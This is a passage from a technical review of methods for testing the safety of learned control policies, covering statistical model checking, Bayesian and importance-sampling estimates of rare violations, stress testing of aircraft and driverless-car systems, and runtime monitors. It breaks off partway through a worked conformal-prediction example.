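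The runs also took place during training, while the policy was still changing and adding random variation to its actions. The final policy may be safer or less safe than it was in these runs. To measure its safety, a developer would have to freeze the policy and test it with new runs.

Averages over seeds can hide large differences between policies. On Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average safety probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five seeds, three policies that never broke the rule and two that always did would give roughly these figures. The average would then describe the training method, but no individual policy would have a safety probability near 0.6.

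### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, adapted statistical model checking to policies that are neural networks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the trained network, and write a formal model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome but leaves the choice of action open.
2. Simulate a run. At each step, give the network a description of the current state, carry out the action it chooses, and draw the next state from the model's probabilities.
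3. Check whether the run satisfied the rule, and record the result.
4. Repeat until there are enough runs for the required accuracy and confidence, then report the share of violations with a confidence interval.

The test case was Racetrack, in which a car must reach a goal on a grid map without hitting a wall. The network chooses how to accelerate, but sometimes the car doesn't respond. The procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so the network can have any size or structure.

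If the formal model is small enough, exhaustive model checking can also calculate the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve. Suppose a network crashes in 5% of runs and the best possible policy crashes in 2% because the car sometimes fails to respond. Further training could then lower the crash rate by at most three percentage points. Gros and colleagues list this comparison with the optimal policy among the uses of their method, along with measuring how risky a network is and checking whether more training improves the network.

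*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method requires a formal, executable model of the task, which is the main practical restriction. Racetrack has one by design, but the warehouse engineers would have to specify how likely people are to step into the crossing. If they had reliable figures for that, they might be able to build a shield. The 2026 drone tests by Curcio and colleagues also sample whole runs of a fixed policy, but they need only a simulator.

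*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), a more recent successor, tests many policies at once and represents each policy by a single 32-bit number. To choose an action, the program combines this number with the current state and feeds the result into a hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. The output determines the action. The program can therefore try many random policies on a very large model without storing a table of actions for any of them.

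When so many policies are tested, some can succeed by chance, so D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted error among the policies. They don't need to know the number of policies in advance, because each new batch gets a fixed fraction of the remaining error and the total never exceeds the original amount.

Developers who keep retraining a policy could use the same scheme. Suppose they permit a total error of 5% and spend half of the remainder on each version. The first version gets 2.5% and needs 368 clean runs to show that its violation probability is at most 1%. The tenth gets about 0.005% and needs 988. The developers can keep testing new versions indefinitely, but each version needs more clean runs than the last.

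Sampling policies in this way can show that a policy with a certain performance exists, but it can't rule out a better one, because the sample may have missed it.

### Bayesian verification during and after training

In most experiments, researchers train a policy first and test it afterwards. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) also use test results to guide training. In their framework, PSyCo, developers set the minimum probability that the policy obeys a rule and how confident they must be that the policy meets that minimum. One experiment required 98% confidence that the policy would obey the rule in at least 85% of runs.

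The test starts from a uniform prior over the probability that a run is clean. After s clean runs and v runs with a violation, Bayes' theorem gives a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. The probability that this distribution assigns to values above 85% is the confidence that the policy meets the requirement. The test accepts the policy when this confidence reaches 98% and rejects it when the confidence falls to 2%.

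If there are no violations, the confidence after s runs is

1 − 0.85^(s + 1)

With a uniform prior, confidence passes 98% after 24 clean runs. The classical bound needs 25, because the prior counts as one clean run. To show with 98% confidence that the violation probability is at most one in a million, either method needs about 3.9 million clean runs.

Belzner and Wirsing intend the confidence requirement to limit the rate of wrong verdicts to 2%, but the test checks its result after every run, so a policy gets many chances to pass. A policy that breaks the rule in 15.1% of runs, slightly more than the 15% allowed, has a 2.0% chance of completing 24 clean runs and passing. It has another 1.2% chance of having one violation in those 24 runs and passing after 36. Later checks add to the total. The 98% is therefore a degree of belief under the uniform prior, not a limit on how often a particular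 bad policy passes.

During training, the program calculates the same kind of confidence from its training runs and uses it to balance reward against safety. When the confidence is below 98%, the program only tries to reduce violations. Above 98%, it gives increasing weight to reward, so that reward and safety count equally at 99%. These training runs come from a policy that keeps changing, and Belzner and Wirsing warn that this confidence needs careful interpretation. They therefore also paused training after every 1,000 runs to test the current policy separately, with up to 1,000 test runs.

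They tried the method on two small tasks. In Particle Dance, the policy has to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without coming too near. Getting closer earns more reward but causes more collisions, so maximizing reward pushes the share of compliant runs down toward the required 85%. The share settled just above that level, though some intermediate policies could fall short of it.

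In Obstacle Run, the policy has to cross a grid of 25 cells while an obstacle moves at random. The policies easily exceeded the 90% requirement because a shorter route also leaves less time for a collision. The difference between the tasks suggests that when reward and safety conflict, a policy trained to meet a probability target will probably end up close to that target.

Neither task had a hard rule, since a run could include up to one collision or up to four, depending on the experiment, and still count as compliant. Even with a hard rule, the tests would have been too short to establish strict compliance, because 1,000 runs without a violation show only, at 98% confidence, that the violation probability is at most about 0.4%.

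### Carrying a test result over to a changed policy

In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) propose limiting how far a retrained policy can differ from the old one so that the old test runs can be reused.

The method applies to policies that choose actions at random from a distribution. It starts with a tested base policy and a limit α on how many times more likely the new policy can make any action. If α is 1.1 and the base policy has a 20% chance of choosing an action in some state, the new policy can have at most a 22% chance of choosing it there.

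The probability of a particular run is a product of many factors: the probability of its starting state, the probability of each action and the probability of each response from the environment. A new policy changes only the action probabilities, and it can multiply each of them by at most α. A run with T actions can therefore become at most αᵀ times as likely. The same holds for every run that breaks the rule, so adding them all up gives

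new bound = old bound × αᵀ

The calculation requires no knowledge of how the environment works, and the bound holds before the new policy is run. This is valuable if the policy will control a real robot.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, on a task where a robot must reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on its violation probability, with 99.99999% confidence. The same number of runs without a violation would have given a bound of about 0.16%, so the base policy must have committed several dozen violations.

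They then adjusted the policy to reach the goal faster. With α = 1.12 and runs of at most 21 actions, the bound rises from 0.9% to about 10%, while the average successful run shortens by 2.1%, from 14.0 to 13.7 actions. At about α = 1.25, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

The real increase in risk was much smaller. Cloete and colleagues ran the adjusted policies 1,000 times at each value of α, and the bounds from these runs all stayed at about 2.5%. The bound carried over from the base policy is lower than this up to about α = 1.05. For larger changes, a new test of 1,000 runs gives a tighter bound, if the developers can run it safely.

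They also tried limits far beyond the range where the bound is useful. At α = 100, a policy trained with the limit took about 14% fewer actions than the base policy, and its measured bound was still about 2.5%. The researchers trained a second policy without regard to the hazard and applied the limit only afterwards. Its average path at the same α went straight through the hazard. The theoretical bound is the same for both policies because it depends only on how far a policy may depart from the base policy, not on whether the changes are dangerous.

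Long runs are the main obstacle. Cloete and colleagues had to make the robot decide a tenth as often as usual and shorten the maximum run from 100 actions to 21. In a warehouse run with 600 actions, letting the bound grow tenfold would allow an α of only about 1.004, so each action could become at most 0.4% more likely in any state. That leaves almost no room for improvement. The bound also assumes that the starting conditions and the environment stay the same, so it doesn't apply if the crossing becomes busier.

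### Sampling compared with exhaustive checking

Sampled runs and exhaustive checks of single decisions can give very different results for the same policy, as a study of simulated colonoscopy shows.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a small capsule with a camera through a virtual colon. The policy receives the camera image as a grid of 16 brightness values and can steer up, down, left or right, or keep its direction. A bright area usually means the wall is close, and steering into the wall could perforate it. The researchers therefore wrote four rules, one for each direction. For example, if the top row is bright and the rest is dark, the policy must not steer up.

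One experiment compared ordinary training with constrained training, which limited the total time the capsule spent touching the wall. For each method, a program checked 300 of the most successful policies by searching all the brightness values covered by a rule for a combination that would make the policy break that rule.

| Rule | Policies that can break it, ordinary training | Policies that can break it, constrained training |
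| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't steer up into a bright area | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Don't steer down into a bright area | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
| Don't steer left into a bright area | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Don't steer right into a bright area | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |

Three of the policies from constrained training obeyed all four rules, and none of the others did. Yet both methods had a 100% success rate at reaching the end of the colon in all four virtual models, so success rates alone would have given no reason to reject any of these policies.

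In one case, a policy acted safely on an image but chose the dangerous direction when a single brightness value changed by 0.18. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the policies may have broken the first rule so often because training seldom included such images. But violations also occurred outside artificial images. In a virtual colon, many of the places where one policy broke the rules were at sharp bends, where steering matters most.

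Exhaustive checking also avoids the problem of choosing among many candidates, because its results do not depend on luck. The result for the three policies is therefore as strong as it would be if the researchers had trained only those three.

However, the result covers only what the rules describe. The rules treat a brightness of at least 0.8 as close to the wall and a brightness of at most 0.6 as clear. If any of the 16 values lies between 0.6 and 0.8, none of the four rules applies to the image. The rules also don't cover the capsule's speed or path. A compliant policy could still touch the wall through a series of permitted movements, and even the constrained training allowed some contact.

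**Listing the unsafe inputs.** Tools that try to find every unsafe input are much faster if they use sampling. A sampling tool splits the inputs into regions, as the exact method does, but tests only random inputs from each region. If all of those inputs are unsafe, it adds the whole region to its list.

Marzari and colleagues tested two sampling methods on the aircraft collision-avoidance network that took the exact method 6,352 seconds. Both finished in under a second, with reported errors of 0.02% and 0.06%. These errors don't include the unsafe inputs that the methods failed to list, which were about 9.5% of the total. A third method in the same comparison had an error of zero and still missed about 9%, so the error must refer to inputs wrongly listed as unsafe.

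For a hard rule, the missing inputs matter more than the mistaken entries. Suppose engineers block the policy's action whenever the input is on the list. The mistaken entries then cause a few unnecessary stops, which is tolerable, but the policy can still take an unsafe action on the 9.5% of unsafe inputs that are missing. If all unsafe inputs are equally common in use, the list makes unsafe actions about ten times rarer.

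A small error would be much more serious in a list of safe inputs. Suppose 0.06% of the inputs on the list were actually unsafe, and a robot made 6,000 decisions per run, all on inputs from the list. If every input on the list were equally likely to occur, the robot would take an average of 3.6 unsafe actions per run.

Coverage was lower for networks that balance a pole on a cart or land a simulated spacecraft, where the sampling methods found only about 76% of the unsafe inputs, with errors of 0.3% to 0.5%. All of these networks were fairly simple and had a small set of possible actions.

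The colonoscopy check and these lists cover only single decisions, so neither shows whether a whole run will obey the rule. Marzari and colleagues note that there are still no standard benchmarks for verifying whole runs. Sampling covers whole runs, but dangerous situations come up in random runs only as often as the simulator produces them, so testers may have to search for rare failures deliberately.

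## Experiments that search for rare violations

Engineers can search for rare violations either to find a single run that breaks the rule, which is called falsification, or to estimate how probable violations are. One confirmed violation is enough to show that a policy doesn't satisfy a hard rule, but it doesn't show how often violations happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, treat falsification and estimation as separate problems, and in their experiments falsification took far fewer runs.

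### Finding one violation

A search program needs information to choose which runs to try next. A yes-or-no verdict provides almost none, because nearly every run is free of violations. The margin from signal temporal logic is more useful because it measures how close a run came to a violation. If the warehouse robot missed a person by 20 centimetres, a small change to that run may produce a violation. The program can alter the person's path slightly, repeat the simulation and keep the changes that reduce the margin.

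A search guided only by the margin may return violations that would hardly ever happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A simulator can nearly always produce such a crash, and the tested car can't avoid it. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure.

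In this method, a reinforcement learning program controls the environment. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. At the end of the run it gets a bonus if the system has failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it hasn't. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable failing run gives the highest total reward.

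Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled program and couldn't see its internal state. Their search program therefore controlled the simulator's random number generator, which let it return to any earlier situation by replaying the same random numbers.

The researchers searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 with three aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 25. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft situations with the same computing time.

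Some of these failures revealed a real weakness: in several three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three pilots got the same instruction. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred aggressively in the wrong direction before complying, which pilots rarely do.

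The researchers chose starting situations that were likely to bring the aircraft close together, and the program then steered each one towards a collision, so the find rates of 18% and 25% are not failure probabilities. In a separate plain simulation, a later prototype had a near mid-air collision in about 0.036% of 75 million encounters.

The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for runs in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and found such runs in 10 situations. When they searched for runs in which only TCAS failed, they found some in 22. After retraining a policy, developers could search the same way for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

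Uesato and colleagues developed a search that works without a graded score. They tested it on a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The final humanoid policies fell too rarely for the researchers to learn from those falls what made a starting position dangerous. They therefore trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from a given starting position, using records from earlier in training, when the policies were weaker and fell more often. They then drew many random starting positions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

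Random testing needed a median of 110,000 runs to find a fall by the humanoid, while the guided search needed 33. For a 95% chance of seeing a fall, random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs, which is more than the humanoid's training had used. For the car, the medians were 1,000 runs with random testing and 5 with the guided search.

They also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting positions that had led to failures during training. For one of the five humanoid policies, this search never found a fall. The policy had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

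More recent work combines falsification with model checking. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) condense records of a policy's runs into a small graph of states and transitions and use a model checker to search it for violations. A search program then runs the policy from the riskiest recorded states and alters states along the way to reach situations that the records hardly cover.

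With a budget of 100 runs per task, the search program flagged 94 violations in a maze task and 86 in a navigation task. The model checker found between 5 and 11 per task. The researchers then added a monitor that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the monitor in place, the model checker found no violations in either task, but the search program still flagged 63 in the maze task and 57 in the navigation task. The model checker's result evidently reflected the graph more than the policy.

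The search program counted a violation whenever a trained network's risk estimate passed a threshold, even if the robot hadn't hit anything. The same network triggered the switch to the cautious policy, so an error in the network would affect both the switch and the test of it. Because the program altered states directly, its counts may also include states that the policy would never reach.

Le and colleagues prove that their method misses a violation with probability at most δ, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Every unsafe run must either appear in the graph or start in a state marked as risky. The risk network must be accurate to within a fixed error everywhere. The program must also recognise unfamiliar situations with a failure probability of at most δ, so the δ in the guarantee is the same one the researchers assumed. In a third task, insulin dosing, the graph reproduced the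 policy's action in only 37% of its states, which makes the first assumption hard to accept there.

### Estimating a probability with importance sampling

Plain sampling is too slow for estimating a very small violation probability p. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, which agrees with the figure from Monteiro and colleagues. If p is one in a million, a robot that makes 1,000 runs a day would need about 274 years to complete them.

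Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in use and Q(x) its probability in the test. After n test runs, the estimate of p is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

Here xᵢ is the situation in run i, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if that run breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is small for situations that the test overrepresents. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever a violation is possible.

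The robot in the earlier example breaks the rule in 1% of runs with a crowded crossing and never otherwise. If the crossing is crowded in 1% of runs, the violation probability is 1 in 10,000. The engineers make the crossing crowded in half of their test runs, so each crowded run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 10,000 test runs they expect 5,000 crowded runs and 50 violations, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need 500,000 runs to produce 50 violations.

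The engineers can also reuse these runs if they revise their view of the operating conditions. If the crossing turns out to be crowded in 20% of runs, they change the weight of a crowded run to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate rises to 20 in 10,000. But any error in the assumed 1% carries over in full to the estimate.

Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur require different tests. Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest way to find a single failure is to keep repeating the most dangerous starting position. For estimation, each position's share of the test should be proportional to its frequency in use multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two positions are equally common in use but one is 100 times as likely to lead to a failure, that one should appear ten times as often in the test. The less dangerous positions have to stay in the test because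 there may be so many of them that together they account for most failures.

This requirement greatly reduced the savings in the experiments. The researchers wanted an estimate within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 runs and plain sampling needed 510,000. The guided method was therefore 34 times as fast at estimating the probability of a fall, although it had been over 3,000 times as fast at finding one.

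The guided method also helped choose between policies. In a comparison of 50 humanoid policies from different stages of training, 36 never fell in plain testing, so plain testing could not rank them. The policy chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain testing.

### Precise estimates that are wrong

Suppose a policy can break the rule in two ways. One has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per run and the other 10⁻⁴, so the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The engineers know only about the first and design a test in which it happens in 10% of runs. Each of these violations has a weight of 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 test runs they see about 1,000 violations and estimate the probability at 10⁻⁵, with a relative standard error of about 3%.

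This estimate is eleven times too low, and nothing in the data reveals the error. The sample contains many violations, the interval is narrow, and a second test of the same design will give almost the same result.

If the test never produces the second kind of violation, more runs won't correct the estimate. If it produces that kind very rarely, the estimate is correct on average but far off in almost every test. Suppose the second kind has a true probability of 10⁻⁴ but occurs in only one test run in a million. Its weight is then 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁶ = 100. About 99% of tests with 10,000 runs will contain no such violation and give an estimate near 10⁻⁵. In the remaining 1%, a single violation adds 100/10,000, which raises the estimate to about 1%. The average over all these tests is the correct value, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

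Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if their network underestimates the risk of some starting positions, a test of limited size will often give too low an estimate. They argue that their tests covered the failures well, because the estimates would have varied widely otherwise. This argument works only if the neglected failures occur in at least some of the tests. Their stronger evidence is a comparison with plain sampling, for which they ran the humanoid 20 million times.

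They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided method as a safeguard, and using the plain result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the computation. In the example above, 30,000 plain runs would have a 95% chance of containing the second kind of violation.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting, or subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the warehouse robot, the engineers could choose six levels, each a smaller distance between the robot and the nearest person, with the violation itself as the last. They start 1,000 runs and save the state of each run that reaches the first level. If 100 runs do, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1. They then start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random events, and count how many reach the second level. They repeat this up to the sixth level.

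If the probability of reaching each level from the one before is 0.1, the violation probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

The whole procedure takes 6,000 runs. If the errors at the six levels are independent, the relative error is about 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice the error is larger, because runs that start from the same saved state tend to resemble each other.

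The method works only if runs pass through the levels on their way to a violation. Suppose the engineers measure the distance to the nearest person the robot can see, but most violations happen when someone steps out from behind a shelf and nobody else is around. Those runs never reach the first level, so the engineers save no states from them. If such a violation occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that the first 1,000 runs contain none. The later runs all start from situations with a visible person nearby. The engineers will then estimate the violation probability at about one in a million, roughly 100 times too low.

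Some rules have no obvious levels, such as those whose monitor reports only "violated" or "not violated". Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no failure signal of this kind, so they decided against comparing their method with subset simulation.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The largest published reductions in the amount of testing needed come from tests of driverless cars. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) simulated highway traffic in which the other vehicles mostly behaved like recorded human drivers. At each step, a program multiplied the natural probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. It then made dangerous manoeuvres more likely for at most one vehicle, the one with the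 highest score.

Feng and colleagues' program changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car because the weights of successive changes multiply. If a tester doubles the probability of a disturbance at each of 20 steps, a run in which all 20 occur has a weight of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With many changes per run, the weights differ so much that a handful of runs determine the estimate.

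To estimate the chance of a crash, the program used simple standard driving models in place of the tested car, because testers may not know how the car's own software works. A poor model makes the test slower but leaves the test's estimate correct on average, because the other vehicles still make some of their manoeuvres with natural probabilities. However, a kind of crash that the models don't predict occurs only about as often as in ordinary traffic. If it had a probability of 1 in 10 million per test, 23,200 tests would have only a 0.2% chance of including it.

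*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the traffic itself by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because almost all driving is uneventful and the program learns nothing about crashes from it, a problem that He and colleagues call the curse of rarity. The method therefore discards the uneventful moments and trains only on the rest. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. With the trained traffic, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of simulated tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weights corrected for this higher crash rate.

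The table compares how many runs each method needed to reach the same precision. Uesato and colleagues aimed for an estimate within a factor of three of the true value, and the target in both driving papers was a margin of 30%.

| Experiment | Failure probability per run | Plain sampling | Guided method | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uesato and colleagues, car | 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,700 | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 15 times |
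| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid | 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 180,000 | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |
| Feng and colleagues (2021), first car | About 1 in 2 million | 43.9 million runs | 87,400 runs | 500 times |
| Feng and colleagues (2021), second car | About 1 in 6 million | 141 million runs | 23,200 runs | 6,000 times |
| Feng and colleagues (2023) | About 1 in 6 million | 190 million runs | 91,000 runs | 2,100 times |

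Guided tests tend to save more runs when failures are rarer. If failures become ten times as rare, plain sampling needs ten times as many runs, while a good guided test still produces failures at a high rate.

In one version of the 2023 experiments, the traffic program learned from the crashes it was causing at the time. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like success, but the resulting test underestimated the car's true crash rate. The researchers could tell because they had also simulated 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. They avoided the problem by using a fixed program to collect the training data.

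Feng and colleagues repeated the 2023 tests with a real car on a highway track and an urban track, where it reacted to simulated vehicles. Across their simulations and track tests, they report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as plain testing. Crashes with the simulated vehicles were harmless, and the track tests used the car's real brakes and steering. But tests with simulated vehicles can't measure how often the car's cameras would fail to detect a real one.

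### Why a guarantee still takes millions of runs

The estimates in the table later agreed with plain sampling. In a safety case, engineers need a limit they can trust without making that comparison. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a limit for a finite number of runs.

They draw a share α of the test situations from a region where they suspect failures and the rest from the normal operating conditions. This mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), so no single run can dominate the result. With a confidence of 1 − β, the violation probability is then at most

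p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

N is the number of runs and V is the variance of the weighted results. V is low when the suspected region closely matches the real failures. The limit holds even if the researchers chose the region badly, but it will be higher.

In one experiment, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights, and it failed from about 1.37% of its starting conditions. After a million runs, the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure probability, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. Some failures fell outside the suspected region. In the cruise control experiment, the failure probability was about 0.85%. Both failure probabilities are thousands of times higher than one in a million.

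For much rarer violations, this formula gives a looser bound than plain sampling with no observed violations. At 95% confidence, its last term is at least 8.6/N, even if no run breaks the rule. Showing that the violation probability is below one in a million would therefore take at least 8.6 million runs, whereas plain sampling needs about 3 million runs without a violation.

A better formula could lower the 8.6, but outside the suspected region the method would still be plain sampling with fewer runs. If half of the runs come from normal conditions, ruling out with 95% confidence an unsuspected kind of violation that has a probability of one in a million takes 6 million runs. Engineers can use fewer only if they already know something about where violations can and can't occur.

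These methods therefore only partly overcome the limits of sampling. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce 100 million runs to tens of thousands if engineers know all the ways in which a policy can fail. Otherwise, ruling out an unknown kind of violation takes at least as many runs as with plain sampling. Comparisons with plain sampling can show that a method works when the probability of a violation is one in a million. At one in a billion, plain sampling would need 100 billion runs to produce a reference value with a 10% error, so engineers would have to assume that the method still works.

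### What the simulator has to get right

All of these estimates describe behavior in a simulator. Feng and colleagues call their 2023 method unbiased because its results agree on average with those of ordinary traffic in the same simulation. If the simulator leaves out a cause of violations, a faster method will still give a wrong answer.

The 2021 traffic simulation shows how such gaps can arise. Its manoeuvres come from recordings of highway driving on dry roads in daylight, so the estimated crash rates don't cover rain or night. A manoeuvre that never appears in the roughly 14,000 recorded lane changes has a probability of zero in the simulation, so the program never tries it. Yet by the zero-failure bound, a manoeuvre absent from 14,000 independent lane changes could still occur as often as once in about 4,700, and the researchers were trying to measure crashes that happen once in millions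 of tests.

Where good accident records exist, researchers can check a simulator's rare events directly. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports such a check for a single roundabout. The simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The simulation also reproduced the mix of crash types in five years of police reports. This is good evidence that the simulator describes human drivers at that roundabout, but it doesn't establish how they would drive around a driverless car.

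He and colleagues distinguish conditions that the tested system doesn't affect, such as the weather, from those it does, such as the behaviour of people who interact with it. Engineers can estimate the probabilities of the first kind from ordinary records, because they are the same whatever the system does. For the second kind, they suggest assuming the worst behaviour that physical limits, laws and regulations allow. In the warehouse, this means assuming that people step out at the worst possible moment, so the robot may fail the test however well it behaves in practice.

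Few other fields have as much data as driving. In a Michigan Engineering article (2023), Shuo Feng says that dense reinforcement learning will also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. The search method may well carry over, but calculating the weights requires the natural probability of every disturbance that the program overrepresents. Driving researchers can estimate these probabilities from millions of miles of recordings, while the developers of a new surgical robot have no comparable data.

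### When a search finds nothing

A search that fails to find a violation is hard to interpret. Adaptive stress testing found no collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations that Lee and colleagues tested, and they couldn't tell in each case whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

A search that finds no violations also gives no confidence bound by itself. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to runs steered by a search program, because they aren't sampled from the operating conditions. The steered runs may have been much harder than normal ones, or they may all have stayed in a harmless part of the simulation.

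Engineers can learn more from a search that finds no violations if they know how often the program finds a violation when one exists. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that the policy can break the rule, and the program finds a violation in 90% of policies that can. A search that finds none then lowers that chance to about 9%.

They could measure the 90% by running the program on older versions of the policy with known violations, or on copies with deliberately introduced faults. But older versions usually fail more often, so their violations may be easier to find, and the introduced faults include only the kinds that the engineers thought of. The success rate for the final policy's remaining flaws could therefore be far lower than 90%. If it were 20%, the same search finding no violations would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 44%.

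## Experiments with monitors on learned policies

A search before deployment can miss violations that a monitor may still catch during operation. Researchers judge a monitor by its miss rate, its false alarm rate and how much warning it gives.

### Learning the signs of a violation

One way to build a monitor is to give a learning program many safe and unsafe runs and let it find what the unsafe ones have in common. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, did this for policies trained by Q-learning. Such a policy calculates a Q-value for each available action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and takes the action with the highest value. The monitor reads these values and doesn't need the network's weights or its training data. The method has five steps:

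1. Run the trained policy many times from different starting states, and label each run safe or unsafe.
2. Group the states. Divide every Q-value by a fixed number d and round up. Two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action.
3. Describe each run by a list of ones and zeros that records which groups it visited.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote "safe" or "unsafe", to predict the label from the list.
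5. In use, update the list after every step and average the trees' predictions to estimate the probability of a violation. Raise an alarm when the upper end of a 95% interval around this estimate reaches 50%.

With d = 5, a state with Q-values of −62, −58 and −61 gives −12, −11 and −12. A state with −64, −59 and −63 gives the same numbers, so both belong to the same group. In a highway driving task, this grouping reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. States in a group have roughly the same estimated return for each action, so the monitor can apply what it learned from one state to others in the group that it has never encountered.

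The monitor can also inherit the policy's mistakes this way. If the policy doesn't recognise a dangerous state, its Q-values there may be the same as in a harmless one, in which case the monitor can't distinguish the two.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 new runs of each policy.

| Task and rule | Training runs (unsafe runs) | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
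| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-Pole: balance a pole on a cart without moving more than 2.4 units from the centre | 2,200 (215) | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car: build up speed to climb a hill without crossing the left border | 2,200 (279) | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway: drive fast without hitting another car | 4,000 (222) | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The miss rate was zero in the first two tasks and 32% in the highway task. The false alarm rates were about 1%, 0.2% and 5%, respectively. The zero miss rates are uncertain, since by the zero-failure bound a monitor that catches 99 out of 99 violations could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

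On the highway, the shortest warning was one step. The researchers let every run finish, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions a driver or an emergency brake could have prevented.

Fewer than half of the highway alarms were real, even though the policy crashed in 6% of its runs. If the policy crashed in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor's false-alarm and missed-crash rates stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 73 would be real.

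Developers can trade warning time for fewer false alarms. When the Cart-Pole monitor raised an alarm only once the lower end of the interval reached 50%, its false alarms fell from 11 to zero, but the shortest warning fell from 67 steps to 8. The interval is useful for adjusting this tradeoff but is a poor measure of the estimate's accuracy. Its width is proportional to the disagreement among the trees divided by the square root of their number, so adding trees narrows it without any new data.

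### Forecasts with a calibrated allowance for error

Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the 50% threshold by experiment, and it comes with no guarantee about misses. Conformal prediction uses a forecast's past errors to set an error allowance that is large enough in a known share of cases, called the coverage. Monitors for temporal logic rules apply it to forecasts of the margin, a number that is positive when a run obeys the rule and negative when the run breaks it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) defines the error in a calibration run as the predicted margin minus the true one, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

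Suppose the warehouse engineers have a program that forecasts, as the robot approaches the crossing, the smallest margin in the rest of the run. They record nine runs and compare each forecast with what happened. In order, the errors in metres are

−0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.4

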